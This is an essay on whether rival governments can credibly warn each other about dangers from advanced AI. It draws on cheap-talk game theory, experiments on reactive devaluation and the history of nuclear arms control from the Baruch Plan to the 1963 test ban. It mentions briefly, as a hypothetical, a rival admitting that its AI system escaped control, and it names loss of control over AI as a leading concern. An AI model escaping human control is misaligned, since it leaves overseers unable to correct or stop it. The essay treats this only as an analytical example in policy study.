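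A true warning failed in this way in July 1914. On July 18, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia, a warning Berlin had already dismissed as bluster. When the ambassador in London reported that Britain might join the war, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that Britain and France might back Russia without really believing that mobilization meant war for Germany, and that they might take it for a bluff and answer with their own.

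Bethmann Hollweg also wanted to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans, so he avoided asking pointed questions about what Britain would do and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

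In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, and its chief of staff put the country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim that the Japanese army was good, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. A government that discovers a danger in its most advanced AI system could be in the same position if the evidence that would persuade a rival would also show the rival how to build the system.

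Fearon's argument explains why talk can fail, but not why it fails in a particular case. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to him, argues that his conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and that when they hold, whether war breaks out is partly chance. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, found that cheap talk can be informative in more situations than Fearon did. In Trager's model, a threatened state can do more than back down or refuse, and an adversary's cheap talk can change beliefs about the adversary's intentions. States often respond to a state they see as hostile by arming, changing alliances or striking first, so that state has a reason not to sound more hostile than it is.

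In Jervis's ranking of the stag hunt's outcomes, a hunter who means to chase a rabbit still prefers that the others wait at their posts. He would therefore promise to stay whatever he planned to do, so the others can't rely on the promise alone. This is a reason to doubt Fearon's more hopeful view that two states would have little trouble agreeing to cooperate if coordination were their only problem.

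### Warnings against the speaker's own interest

In the constructed example, the rival's silence would be far better evidence than a warning. Only a sincere rival stays silent, and it does so nine times as often when the danger is low as when it is high. If the rival stays silent, the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is high falls from 20 percent to under 3, even if the listener started with only 10 percent trust in the rival.

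The same reasoning applies to a warning from someone the listener expects to play down the danger. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert studied how a rational decision-maker uses imperfect advice, and found that biased advice can be worth having even when neutral advice is no harder to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy. When a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser couldn't provide.

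Suppose a leader puts the chance that an AI program is highly dangerous at 20 percent and will pause it only if that estimate rises above 55 percent. A neutral adviser warns 80 percent of the time if the danger is high and 20 percent if it is low. That adviser's warning raises the leader's estimate to 50 percent, so the program continues, as it would have without advice. An adviser who strongly favors racing warns only 30 percent of the time if the danger is high and 5 percent if it is low. A warning from this adviser raises the estimate to 60 percent, and the leader pauses the program. The adviser who favors racing usually fails to warn when the danger is high, but only that adviser's warning can change the leader's decision.

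Calvert concluded that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek out sources that share its leanings, a practice called selective exposure. A skeptical government can therefore have good reason to consult its own skeptics and ignore a frightened rival. The skeptics will usually favor racing, and in the example that advice lowers the leader's estimate of the danger from 20 percent to 16. A worried government that consults worried advisers will tend to raise its estimate.

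A warning against the speaker's own interest also persuades only if listeners agree about what that interest is. When Amodei called for American AI companies to slow down, he was asking for limits on his own business, which some listeners would count in his favor. But the Global Times could point to his support for chip restrictions and see an advantage for him in the same appeal. To be believed, a speaker would have to warn of a danger when every plausible motive, including rivalry, gave it a reason to stay quiet.

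### Reputation and other speakers

All of this assumes a single encounter, but rivals deal with each other for decades. Fearon allowed that a reputation can make talk believable if they meet often enough in sufficiently similar circumstances. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models how this happens when one party doesn't know the other's motives. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. But an opportunist can earn credibility in the same way, and at some point it gains more by using that credibility to deceive. Suppose an opportunist could gain 1 from each of ten false alarms about minor dangers. It does better to be honest all ten times if its rival will then believe a later false alarm that gains it 20.

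A record of accurate warnings about small dangers is therefore weakest as evidence when the speaker has most to gain from lying. Loss of control over AI, the danger that worries many AI researchers most, makes this problem worse because nobody can check a warning about it against a past catastrophe of the same kind. After a disaster, there might also be no chance to punish a speaker that had lied or reward one that had been right.

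The listener can also consult several biased speakers, but Lu (2017) found that comparing them does not reveal the whole truth once each speaker's own knowledge may be slightly wrong. If the result has to hold under many different beliefs about those errors, the speakers convey only an interval in which the truth lies, as a single speaker does. The listener does best with speakers whose biases are small and opposite. A government weighing a rival's warning about AI might consult a foreign scientist who wants slightly more restraint than it does and a domestic engineer who wants slightly less. If both say that the danger is high, the engineer's view should count for more, because the engineer was less likely to say so.

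Adding a second adviser can also make the first less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult either or both of two advisers. One shares the leader's aims but knows less, and the other is an expert who knows more but is more biased. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may have to drop the like-minded adviser to keep the expert truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the expert instead. By this reasoning, a rival's experts may speak less frankly to a government that also consults its own experts.

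### Audiences at home

A leader who warns a rival in public also alarms people at home, which can make the warning more or less believable. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when each happens in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations holds, and each audience chooses between two actions. The speaker can be believed in public only if, in each situation, the speaker does at least as well by telling both audiences the truth as by misleading both.

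Suppose a danger is low. A leader would gain 2 by frightening the rival into slowing down, so the rival can't believe a private warning. A false warning in public would also persuade the leader's own legislature to impose needless rules on domestic companies. The leader would lose 3 from those rules, and so lose 1 overall. If the leader also prefers to tell the truth when the danger is high, the rival can believe a public warning that it would have to ignore in private.

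If the needless rules would reduce the leader's payoff by only 1, a false alarm yields a net gain of 1. Neither the rival nor the legislature can then believe a public warning, although the legislature could have believed a private one. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. A government that wants to frighten its rival can become unable to inform its own citizens about the same danger.

A witness can also make what a speaker tells the main listener less informative. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to conversations with witnesses. In one of its cases, a witness raises the bias from δ in a two-person conversation to δ + δ², so a bias of 0.08 becomes 0.0864. The speaker can convey three messages only when the bias is below about 0.083, so with a witness present the speaker can convey only two.

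Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement at a summit were public, heads of state might play to their voters and say nothing of substance to each other. A leader might learn more from a rival in private, but the rival also risks less by exaggerating a danger there, because the warning doesn't frighten people at home.

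## Do people reject a proposal because an adversary made it?

A rational listener discounts a rival's words only as far as the rival's likely motives justify, but real people may discount them more. One form of this is reactive devaluation, the psychologists' term for thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

In a hypothetical example, an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a rival state is hostile, and then the rival cuts its army. The official believes a hostile state would do this 20 percent of the time, perhaps because it was short of money, and a friendly state 60 percent of the time. Given those beliefs, he should lower the chance of hostility to about 57 percent. If he stays at 80 percent, he is discounting the cut more than his beliefs justify. But a second official could consistently stay at 80 percent because he thinks a friendly state is no more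 likely than a hostile one to cut its army. Outsiders who hear only the 80 percent figure can't tell which kind of official they are dealing with.

### John Foster Dulles and "inherent bad faith"

The best-known study of this problem in a real leader is Holsti's (1962) *The belief system and national images*, which examines John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti started from the premise that leaders act on their image of another country, whether or not it is accurate. He extracted some 3,500 statements about the Soviet Union from more than 400 of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and appearances before Congress.

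Holsti reduced each statement to a simple assertion and scored its parts. In "the Soviet Union is hostile", for example, the verb scores +3 because it ties the country firmly to the description, and "hostile" scores −3, for a product of −9. Holsti used these scores to track four of Dulles's views over time: how friendly Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how well its policies were succeeding, and whether it was good or bad in general.

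When Dulles described Soviet policy as friendlier, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. His general opinion of the country hardly changed. Holsti called this view an image of "inherent bad faith". For example, when Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

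A government can't improve its standing with someone who holds such an image. That person takes its hostile acts as proof that it is hostile, and its friendly acts as a sign that pressure is working and should continue. Dulles saw the Soviet Union as the aggressor, yet he interpreted its concessions much as the aggressor in the deterrence model interprets its victim's concessions, as a reason to keep pushing.

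Holsti's scores don't prove that Dulles was wrong. The Soviet economy may really have needed the soldiers, and a weaker state may well behave better. Dulles was also speaking in public and had to keep Congress and the European allies willing to pay for defense, so he had a reason to credit Western strength whatever he privately believed. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* concludes that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, though only by 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

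### The same proposal under different names

Experimenters can test whether the source of a proposal matters by attributing the same proposal to different people. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a survey of American passers-by that Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues carried out in 1986. Under the proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons, then keep cutting until neither had any nuclear weapons early in the twenty-first century. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed this shortly before the survey. The researchers told some people that the proposal came from Gorbachev, others that it came from President Reagan, and the rest that it came from a group of strategy analysts. They counted only the answers of people who said they had not heard of it before.

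Of those who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent judged it even-handed or favorable to the United States, compared with 80 percent of those who thought it came from the analysts and 44 percent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. Most of the gap between the two leaders was therefore a penalty for Gorbachev, whose name lowered approval by 36 points relative to the analysts, while Reagan's raised it by only 10.

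A second experiment concerned a dispute at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises. One was for Stanford to immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. The other was for it to sell all the shares in two years if South Africa had not made enough progress in dismantling apartheid.

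| What students heard about Stanford's plans | Students who thought the immediate partial sale was the bigger concession |
|---|---|
| It was about to adopt the two-year deadline | 85% |
| Neither plan was imminent | 69% |
| It was about to adopt the immediate partial sale | 40% |

Students thought less of whichever compromise Stanford was ready to adopt. General distrust of Stanford can't explain this, because both compromises would have come from the university. Students may have preferred the other one because they couldn't have it. They may also have reasoned that Stanford would choose the compromise it minded least.

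Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested people living through a violent conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews read a real Israeli peace plan and rated it lower when told it was Palestinian than when told it was their own government's. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when the researchers credited it to the other side.

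The "other side" could also be a political opponent at home. Jewish hawks, like Arabs, thought that a proposal credited to the dovish Israeli government of the time was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. People may therefore resist a rival country's safety appeal both because of where it comes from and because of which of their fellow citizens support it.

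### When devaluation is sound inference

One objection to these experiments is that the source of a proposal is evidence about what it contains. Few Americans in 1986 could work out whether halving long-range weapons would favor Moscow, which had a different mix of missiles, bombers and submarines. They could reasonably assume that Gorbachev had worked it out and would not have proposed something that hurt his country. A plan's wording can also be ambiguous. If an agreement provides for "appropriate inspections", a reader may expect thorough inspections from an ally and token ones from an enemy. Maoz and colleagues examined such differences in interpretation in their third study.

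The inference becomes weaker when both sides can gain. Someone who concludes that a plan is bad for America because it is good for Russia is assuming that one side's gain is always the other's loss. That may be roughly true of a border dispute. But a treaty that made nuclear war less likely would help both countries, so a Soviet leader could sincerely want it without wanting to harm the United States.

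In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Maoz held the author of a proposal constant. Israeli Jews read a news report that the Palestinians had accepted a concession offered by Israel, or a report that they had rejected it. The reported reaction changed how respondents rated the concession, so people respond to an adversary's approval or disapproval even when their own side wrote the terms. The experiment still doesn't separate bias from inference, because the Palestinians' reaction is evidence of what the concession was worth to them.

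An experimenter could do better by first asking people how likely a hostile rival and a friendly one would each be to make a certain offer, then showing them the offer and comparing their new opinion with the one their own estimates imply. If they discount the offer more than those estimates justify, they are making a mistake by their own standards. The calculation is the same as in the example of the army cut, and it works even if their starting beliefs about the rival are wrong.

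An experimenter could also tell people afterwards that a coin toss had decided which name went on the proposal. Someone who had rated the proposal lower only because of what the name implied about it should then rate it like a person who never saw a name. If the rating stayed low, the name would have affected it in a way that can't be justified as an inference about the proposal.

A third test uses statements against the speaker's interest, such as a rival's admission that its own AI system escaped control. A rational listener should often find such an admission more convincing than the same report from a neutral party, while a listener who discounts everything the rival says will find it less convincing.

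Experimenters can also leave the rival's name out. *Can Rising Powers Reassure* (Powers and Strange, 2023) asked American think-tank staff and members of the public about an imaginary rising power whose foreign aid and investment either supported the existing order or challenged it. Adding a version that named China would show how much the name changes the way people interpret the same conduct, though their answers would also reflect what they already know about China.

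### Americans judging Chinese reassurances

The newer experiments on China mostly vary what is said rather than who says it. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. Everyone read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said concerns about China's overseas infrastructure program, the Belt and Road Initiative, were overstated. Some read only that, while others also read one of three reasons: that China was waiving and restructuring African countries' debts, that the program benefited everyone including the United States, or that criticism of it was hypocritical because America invested in Africa too. Respondents then rated the threat from the program on a scale of 0 to 6.

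The debt relief, which would cost China money, lowered think-tank researchers' rating of the threat by 0.5 points. The appeal to mutual gains lowered the rating by about as much among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts. The complaint about hypocrisy raised it by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. So a rival's arguments can still persuade a suspicious audience, but a demand for equal treatment that the rival may consider modest can backfire.

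None of the messages reassured the policymakers, who were former officials from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations. They already saw more of a threat than the other respondents did, by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Their response resembles Dulles's image of the Soviet Union, but there were only 255 of them, about 64 for each version of the text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. It also can't test for reactive devaluation, because Wang was the speaker in every version and no respondents heard the same reassurance from someone else.

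One experiment found that a messenger's party made little difference to how people responded to a warning. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, Americans read warnings about China from Democratic or Republican messengers. The warnings increased support for an assertive foreign policy among members of both parties, whichever party the messenger belonged to. This is evidence that people don't judge every message by its source. But the messengers were American, and people accept a warning about a foreign rival more easily than a warning from that rival.

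No experiment seems to have put American and Chinese names on the same AI safety proposal. The closest evidence is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States. Respondents chose between packages of AI rules. Across the seven countries together, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The choices did not involve who had proposed the rules, so people who favor international rules in the abstract might still reject the same rules if China or the United States proposed them.

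### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

Dislike of a remedy can also make people doubt the problem it is meant to solve, whoever describes it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) called this "solution aversion." They showed Americans a scientific statement about how far temperatures would rise, together with a proposed response to climate change. When the response was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as far as the statement indicated. When the response relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55 percent did. The choice of remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

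Democrats had less reason to dislike either remedy, so this result doesn't show that Republicans are more prone to the error. In another of the experiments, on violent home break-ins, the proposed remedy was either looser or tighter gun laws. When the remedy was looser laws, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

A person can reject a remedy as too burdensome without changing their estimate of the danger. In solution aversion, dislike of the remedy lowers that estimate, and the person experiences this as skepticism about the evidence rather than reluctance to accept the burden. A government that expects an AI pause to leave it permanently in second place therefore has a motive to conclude that the danger is small. A government that would gain from the pause has the opposite motive, and may come to believe its own warnings for that reason.

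Part of this effect may also be reasonable inference. A reader who sees a forecast of warming next to a call for regulation may suspect that people who already wanted regulation chose the forecast. An experimenter could test this by having one source describe the danger and a second, unconnected source propose the remedy. If people still doubted the danger more when they disliked the remedy, suspicion of the first source's motives would not explain the difference.

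### Do leaders react as ordinary people do?

Most of these experiments used students, passers-by or members of the public, who don't decide whether to accept a treaty. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, officials and military officers. He found that the two groups' reactions differed reliably in only 19 of 162 comparisons.

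Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result but questioned what it means. Few of the experiments had a clear effect on either elites or the public, and two groups that don't react will look alike. In the 28 comparisons where the public did react, elites differed from it 43 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, because selecting comparisons with a strong public reaction includes some where the reaction was strong by chance.

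Their figures are more encouraging for research on biases. Elites and the public differed in only 5 of the 24 comparisons that concerned a well-established psychological bias, but in 27 of the other 66, before any correction for the number of tests. If reactive devaluation resembles those biases, officials are probably not immune to it.

Officials know more than passers-by about weapons and about the rival, so they should have less need to judge a proposal by who made it. But they can also be too sure of their knowledge. Lin and Ralston cite research by Jeffrey Friedman in which national security officials gave statements a 90 percent chance of being true, but only 58 percent of those statements were true. Someone that certain of a rival's hostility will barely change their mind after a friendly act, even if they reason correctly from that belief.

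Leaders also decide with advisers, which may not help. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors compared how individuals and small groups judged an adversary's resolve. The groups started with higher estimates than the individuals and changed them less when given new information.

Officials are often advised to try to see the situation as their rival does. Abbe (2026), in a study of how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, considers this necessary but warns that it can make conflict worse. American observers tend to project their own outlook onto the Chinese, and Chinese observers tend to assume they face an adversary. An American official who would propose a joint pause only to protect a lead may carefully imagine himself in Beijing's position and conclude that a Chinese proposal has the same purpose.

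## Were nuclear control proposals really attempts to protect a lead?

Officials who receive a proposal from a rival have to guess its purpose. Historians can sometimes check the guess decades later against what both governments wrote in private. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union called the plan a way to keep the American monopoly. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear testing. China, a little over a year away from its first test, called the treaty a fraud.

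Both accusations were that the proposal would keep the leader ahead and that the leader had made it for that reason. A proposal's terms are often enough to judge its effects, but judging motives requires private records.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. It would have put atomic energy under international control. A country that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto, as OSTI's *International Control* recounts. The United States would reduce its stock of bombs in stages, each beginning only once the matching stage of control was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

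Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them, finished or unfinished, within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Only then would governments consider how to check compliance. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

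| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first | International control takes effect in stages | Every country bans and destroys atomic weapons |
| What happens later | The United States reduces its stockpile after each stage | Governments work out how to check compliance |
| Who has bombs in the meantime | The United States | Nobody, if everyone complies |
| What could go wrong | The Soviet Union accepts control and the United States then keeps its bombs | The United States disarms and the Soviet Union secretly builds a bomb |

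Each proposed sequence of steps exposed one side to the worst outcome in Jervis's stag hunt, which is to show restraint when the other side does not. Baruch's stages protected the United States from this risk but required the Soviet Union to trust that the Americans would complete them. Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the United States instead.

The Americans would also have kept an advantage after giving up their last bomb, because they would still have known how to build one. If the agreement had collapsed, they could have rearmed sooner than a country that had never finished a bomb. The Soviet complaint about the plan's effect was therefore largely correct, even if every American involved was sincere.

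The dispute over the veto followed the same pattern. A veto would let a great power caught building bombs block its own punishment, but removing it would let a majority decide whether the Soviet Union was guilty, and Soviet leaders could see how that majority was likely to vote. When the commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, ten countries voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

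### What Moscow wanted in 1946

David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, examines Stalin's correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946, Molotov told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs.

However, the Soviet position made Moscow seem opposed to the whole idea of inspection, as Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist who advised the Soviet delegation, had written to Molotov that month. American delegates soon made the same point. On November 7, Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

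The timing suggests that Moscow accepted inspection because it was losing an argument. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had also ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Holloway cautions that the care Stalin and Molotov took over their position does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticize the American plan and offer a coherent alternative. On this evidence, Gromyko's proposal fits the definition of a ploy at least as well as Baruch's does.

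Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin understood that President Truman would not give up his. This recollection fits two explanations. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, in which case no American offer could have succeeded. Or he may have wanted one because he expected Truman to keep his, in which case a more convincing offer might have made a difference. Gromyko was also describing another man's intentions long after the fact.

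Soviet cables can't reveal what the Americans intended. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviewed the period from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". An American who was sure that Moscow would refuse could support Baruch's plan without expecting to give up any bombs, and a Soviet official who was sure that Washington would refuse could support a total ban just as safely. A proposal is therefore weak evidence of sincerity when its author expects the rival to reject it, however much it would require of both sides if carried out.

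### Fallout and the calls for a test ban

The next long dispute, over nuclear tests, began with a danger that scientists could measure. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The test, called Bravo, had a force of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, although the testers had expected 8. The radioactive debris, or fallout, made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

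The Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, while its internal studies were raising questions about radioactive strontium in food. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, played down fallout and believed that the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviets, which looks like solution aversion. In 2001, American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

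The Soviet Union had been calling for a test ban since the mid-1950s, and at the end of March 1958 it announced that it was halting its own tests, as it would again from 1985 to 1987. Strauss thought the Americans would give the Russians a triumph if they joined in. Philip Farley, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, and two colleagues were less hostile. They thought the Soviets probably did want a ban, because it would be a fairly easy way to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons and might help Moscow resist Chinese pressure to supply them. In this account, the Soviet appeal was sincere, but fallout was not the main reason for it.

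American supporters of a ban had mixed motives too. In 1954, President Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot" and show that Americans were not warmongers. In March 1958, a government panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon. A ban would therefore leave the United States with important technical advantages. The White House science advisers used this finding to persuade Eisenhower.

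A Soviet official who had seen Bethe's report would have taken it as written proof that the Americans wanted to freeze their lead. But in August, Eisenhower gave Strauss a different reason for stopping. He said the Atomic Energy Commission's policy "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." The science advisers may have stressed the lead mainly to win over colleagues who cared about it.

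### Hidden tests and miscounted earthquakes

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They studied air samples, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. They agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

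The day after they finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. Formal talks on a permanent ban began on October 31. All three countries hurried through more tests in the last weeks before the talks, and American data from some of these tests caused the first crisis of the negotiations.

The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded from a series of underground explosions called Hardtack II that earthquakes were harder to tell apart from bombs than the experts had thought. It also raised its estimate of how many earthquakes were as strong as a small underground test. Both findings meant a treaty would need more inspections. When the Americans announced this in January 1959, Soviet diplomats called it a diversion and insisted that the Geneva report was the only technical basis for the talks. Secretary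 of State Dulles foresaw that Moscow would regard the change as "a breach of faith".

The new figures were wrong because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets had challenged the numbers, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that a review did not find the error for several years. The mistake caused the kind of delay that a dishonest opponent of a ban would have wanted, but nothing in Burr and Montford's account suggests that the Americans had falsified the figures.

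Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a test ban, argued in 1958 that a country could cheat by weakening the tremors from an underground explosion. Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed. The physicist Albert Latter then worked out a method called "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that much less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. Bethe presented the idea to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. He was embarrassed because it implied that their government might cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists disputed that the method was practical.

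Decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in an underground cavity, made trust harder to establish. A year with no detected tests is a sign that a country has kept its word if seismographs would register most secret tests, but it is much less reassuring if the country could have muffled its bombs. Soviet scientists also had reason to ask why the theory came from a laboratory system whose leaders wanted to keep testing, though the answer did not affect whether a cavity would muffle a bomb.

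### Spies, inspectors and the number three

The Soviets at first demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections. In May 1959, Khrushchev proposed that the countries instead agree in advance on a fixed number of visits each year, so nobody would have to vote on each one. He thought the number did not need to be large, since the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

In the early 1960s, the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year. That number was based on visiting 20 percent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Soviet Union usually offered three inspections. By late 1962, American officials thought eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work.

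Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors in a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which tremors to visit and always recognize a test when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a country that hides one test | Chance of catching a country that hides five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 8 | 8% | 35% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

The final difference between five inspections and three was small compared with what the Americans had already conceded. Counting earthquakes correctly could have mattered more. If there had been only 50 unidentified tremors, three inspections would have given a 28 percent chance of catching a country that hid five tests, which is a better chance than five inspections would have given among 100 tremors. Inspectors could also have improved these odds by using intelligence to choose sites. The statistician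 John Tukey was working on such methods in 1959.

The American and Soviet governments were also bargaining over whether inspection would expose the Soviet Union to spying, as well as over the chance of catching a cheat. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favored inspection worked for governments that wanted to send spies into the Soviet Union. American records partly support him. Eisenhower hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society by placing "qualified observers" inside it, and the Americans were already flying spy planes over the country. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down one of these planes, a U-2, ruining the chance of an agreement at a summit in Paris that month.

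American officials also had a genuine technical reason for wanting inspectors, because they believed that instruments alone couldn't show whether a suspicious tremor came from a bomb. But an inspector who checked compliance with a treaty could also gather intelligence. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that he also kept inspectors out because they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Inspection would therefore have harmed the Soviet Union more than the United States, even if the Soviets didn't intend to cheat.

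### The end of the moratorium

On September 1, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed testing. Americans who had always considered the moratorium a trick saw this as confirmation. It was evidence that the Soviet Union could abandon a promise to stop testing when under pressure. But Khrushchev had halted tests for almost three years, and his military, like Kennedy's, had been pressing him to resume. The Soviet Union also broke the moratorium openly, whereas Teller had warned about secret underground tests.

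Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a stronger reason to reach some agreement, but they still couldn't settle the terms of inspection.

The United States and the Soviet Union finally agreed on a test ban by leaving out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed with Britain on August 5, 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In April 1959, Eisenhower had offered a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere, but Khrushchev had rejected it because it did not cover every test. Some of the strongest American opponents of a full ban accepted the 1963 treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it on condition that underground testing continued and that the United States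 improved its ability to monitor other countries.

### Moscow and Beijing on the danger of nuclear war

By 1963, Moscow was arguing with Beijing about how bad a nuclear war would be. At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in 1957, Mao Zedong had said that if half of humanity died in such a war, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. He also called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger", meaning it looked more frightening than it was. According to a hostile account of the quarrel in Taiwan Today, Khrushchev told the Soviet parliament in December 1962 that people who called imperialism a paper tiger should remember that it had "nuclear teeth".

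These statements are uncertain evidence of what either man expected from a war. A country without nuclear weapons has a reason to play them down, so that a rival can't use them to frighten it. Mao's actions also suggest that he thought the bomb was important. He authorized a full nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. According to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), he thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing.

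The Soviets helped China at first and promised it a sample bomb, but the arrangement began to break down in June 1959 and they never delivered the bomb. Time's *The Nonsigners* reported that the Chinese later said Khrushchev had broken his promise because he wanted to please Eisenhower before the two met at Camp David that year. Beijing therefore already suspected that Moscow would put an understanding with Washington ahead of Chinese security.

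In the summer of 1963, the Soviet government began arguing publicly that China should not have the bomb. It said in August that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would exhaust its economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. An American intelligence memorandum published by the National Security Archive noted that the Soviet arguments were largely the same ones the United States used against the spread of nuclear weapons. Moscow also accused Beijing of being willing to risk a world nuclear war for communism.

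In 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, it dismissed the American plan for nuclear control as a way to keep a monopoly. China was now making the same charge against the Soviet Union, which had since built a large arsenal.

### "A big fraud"

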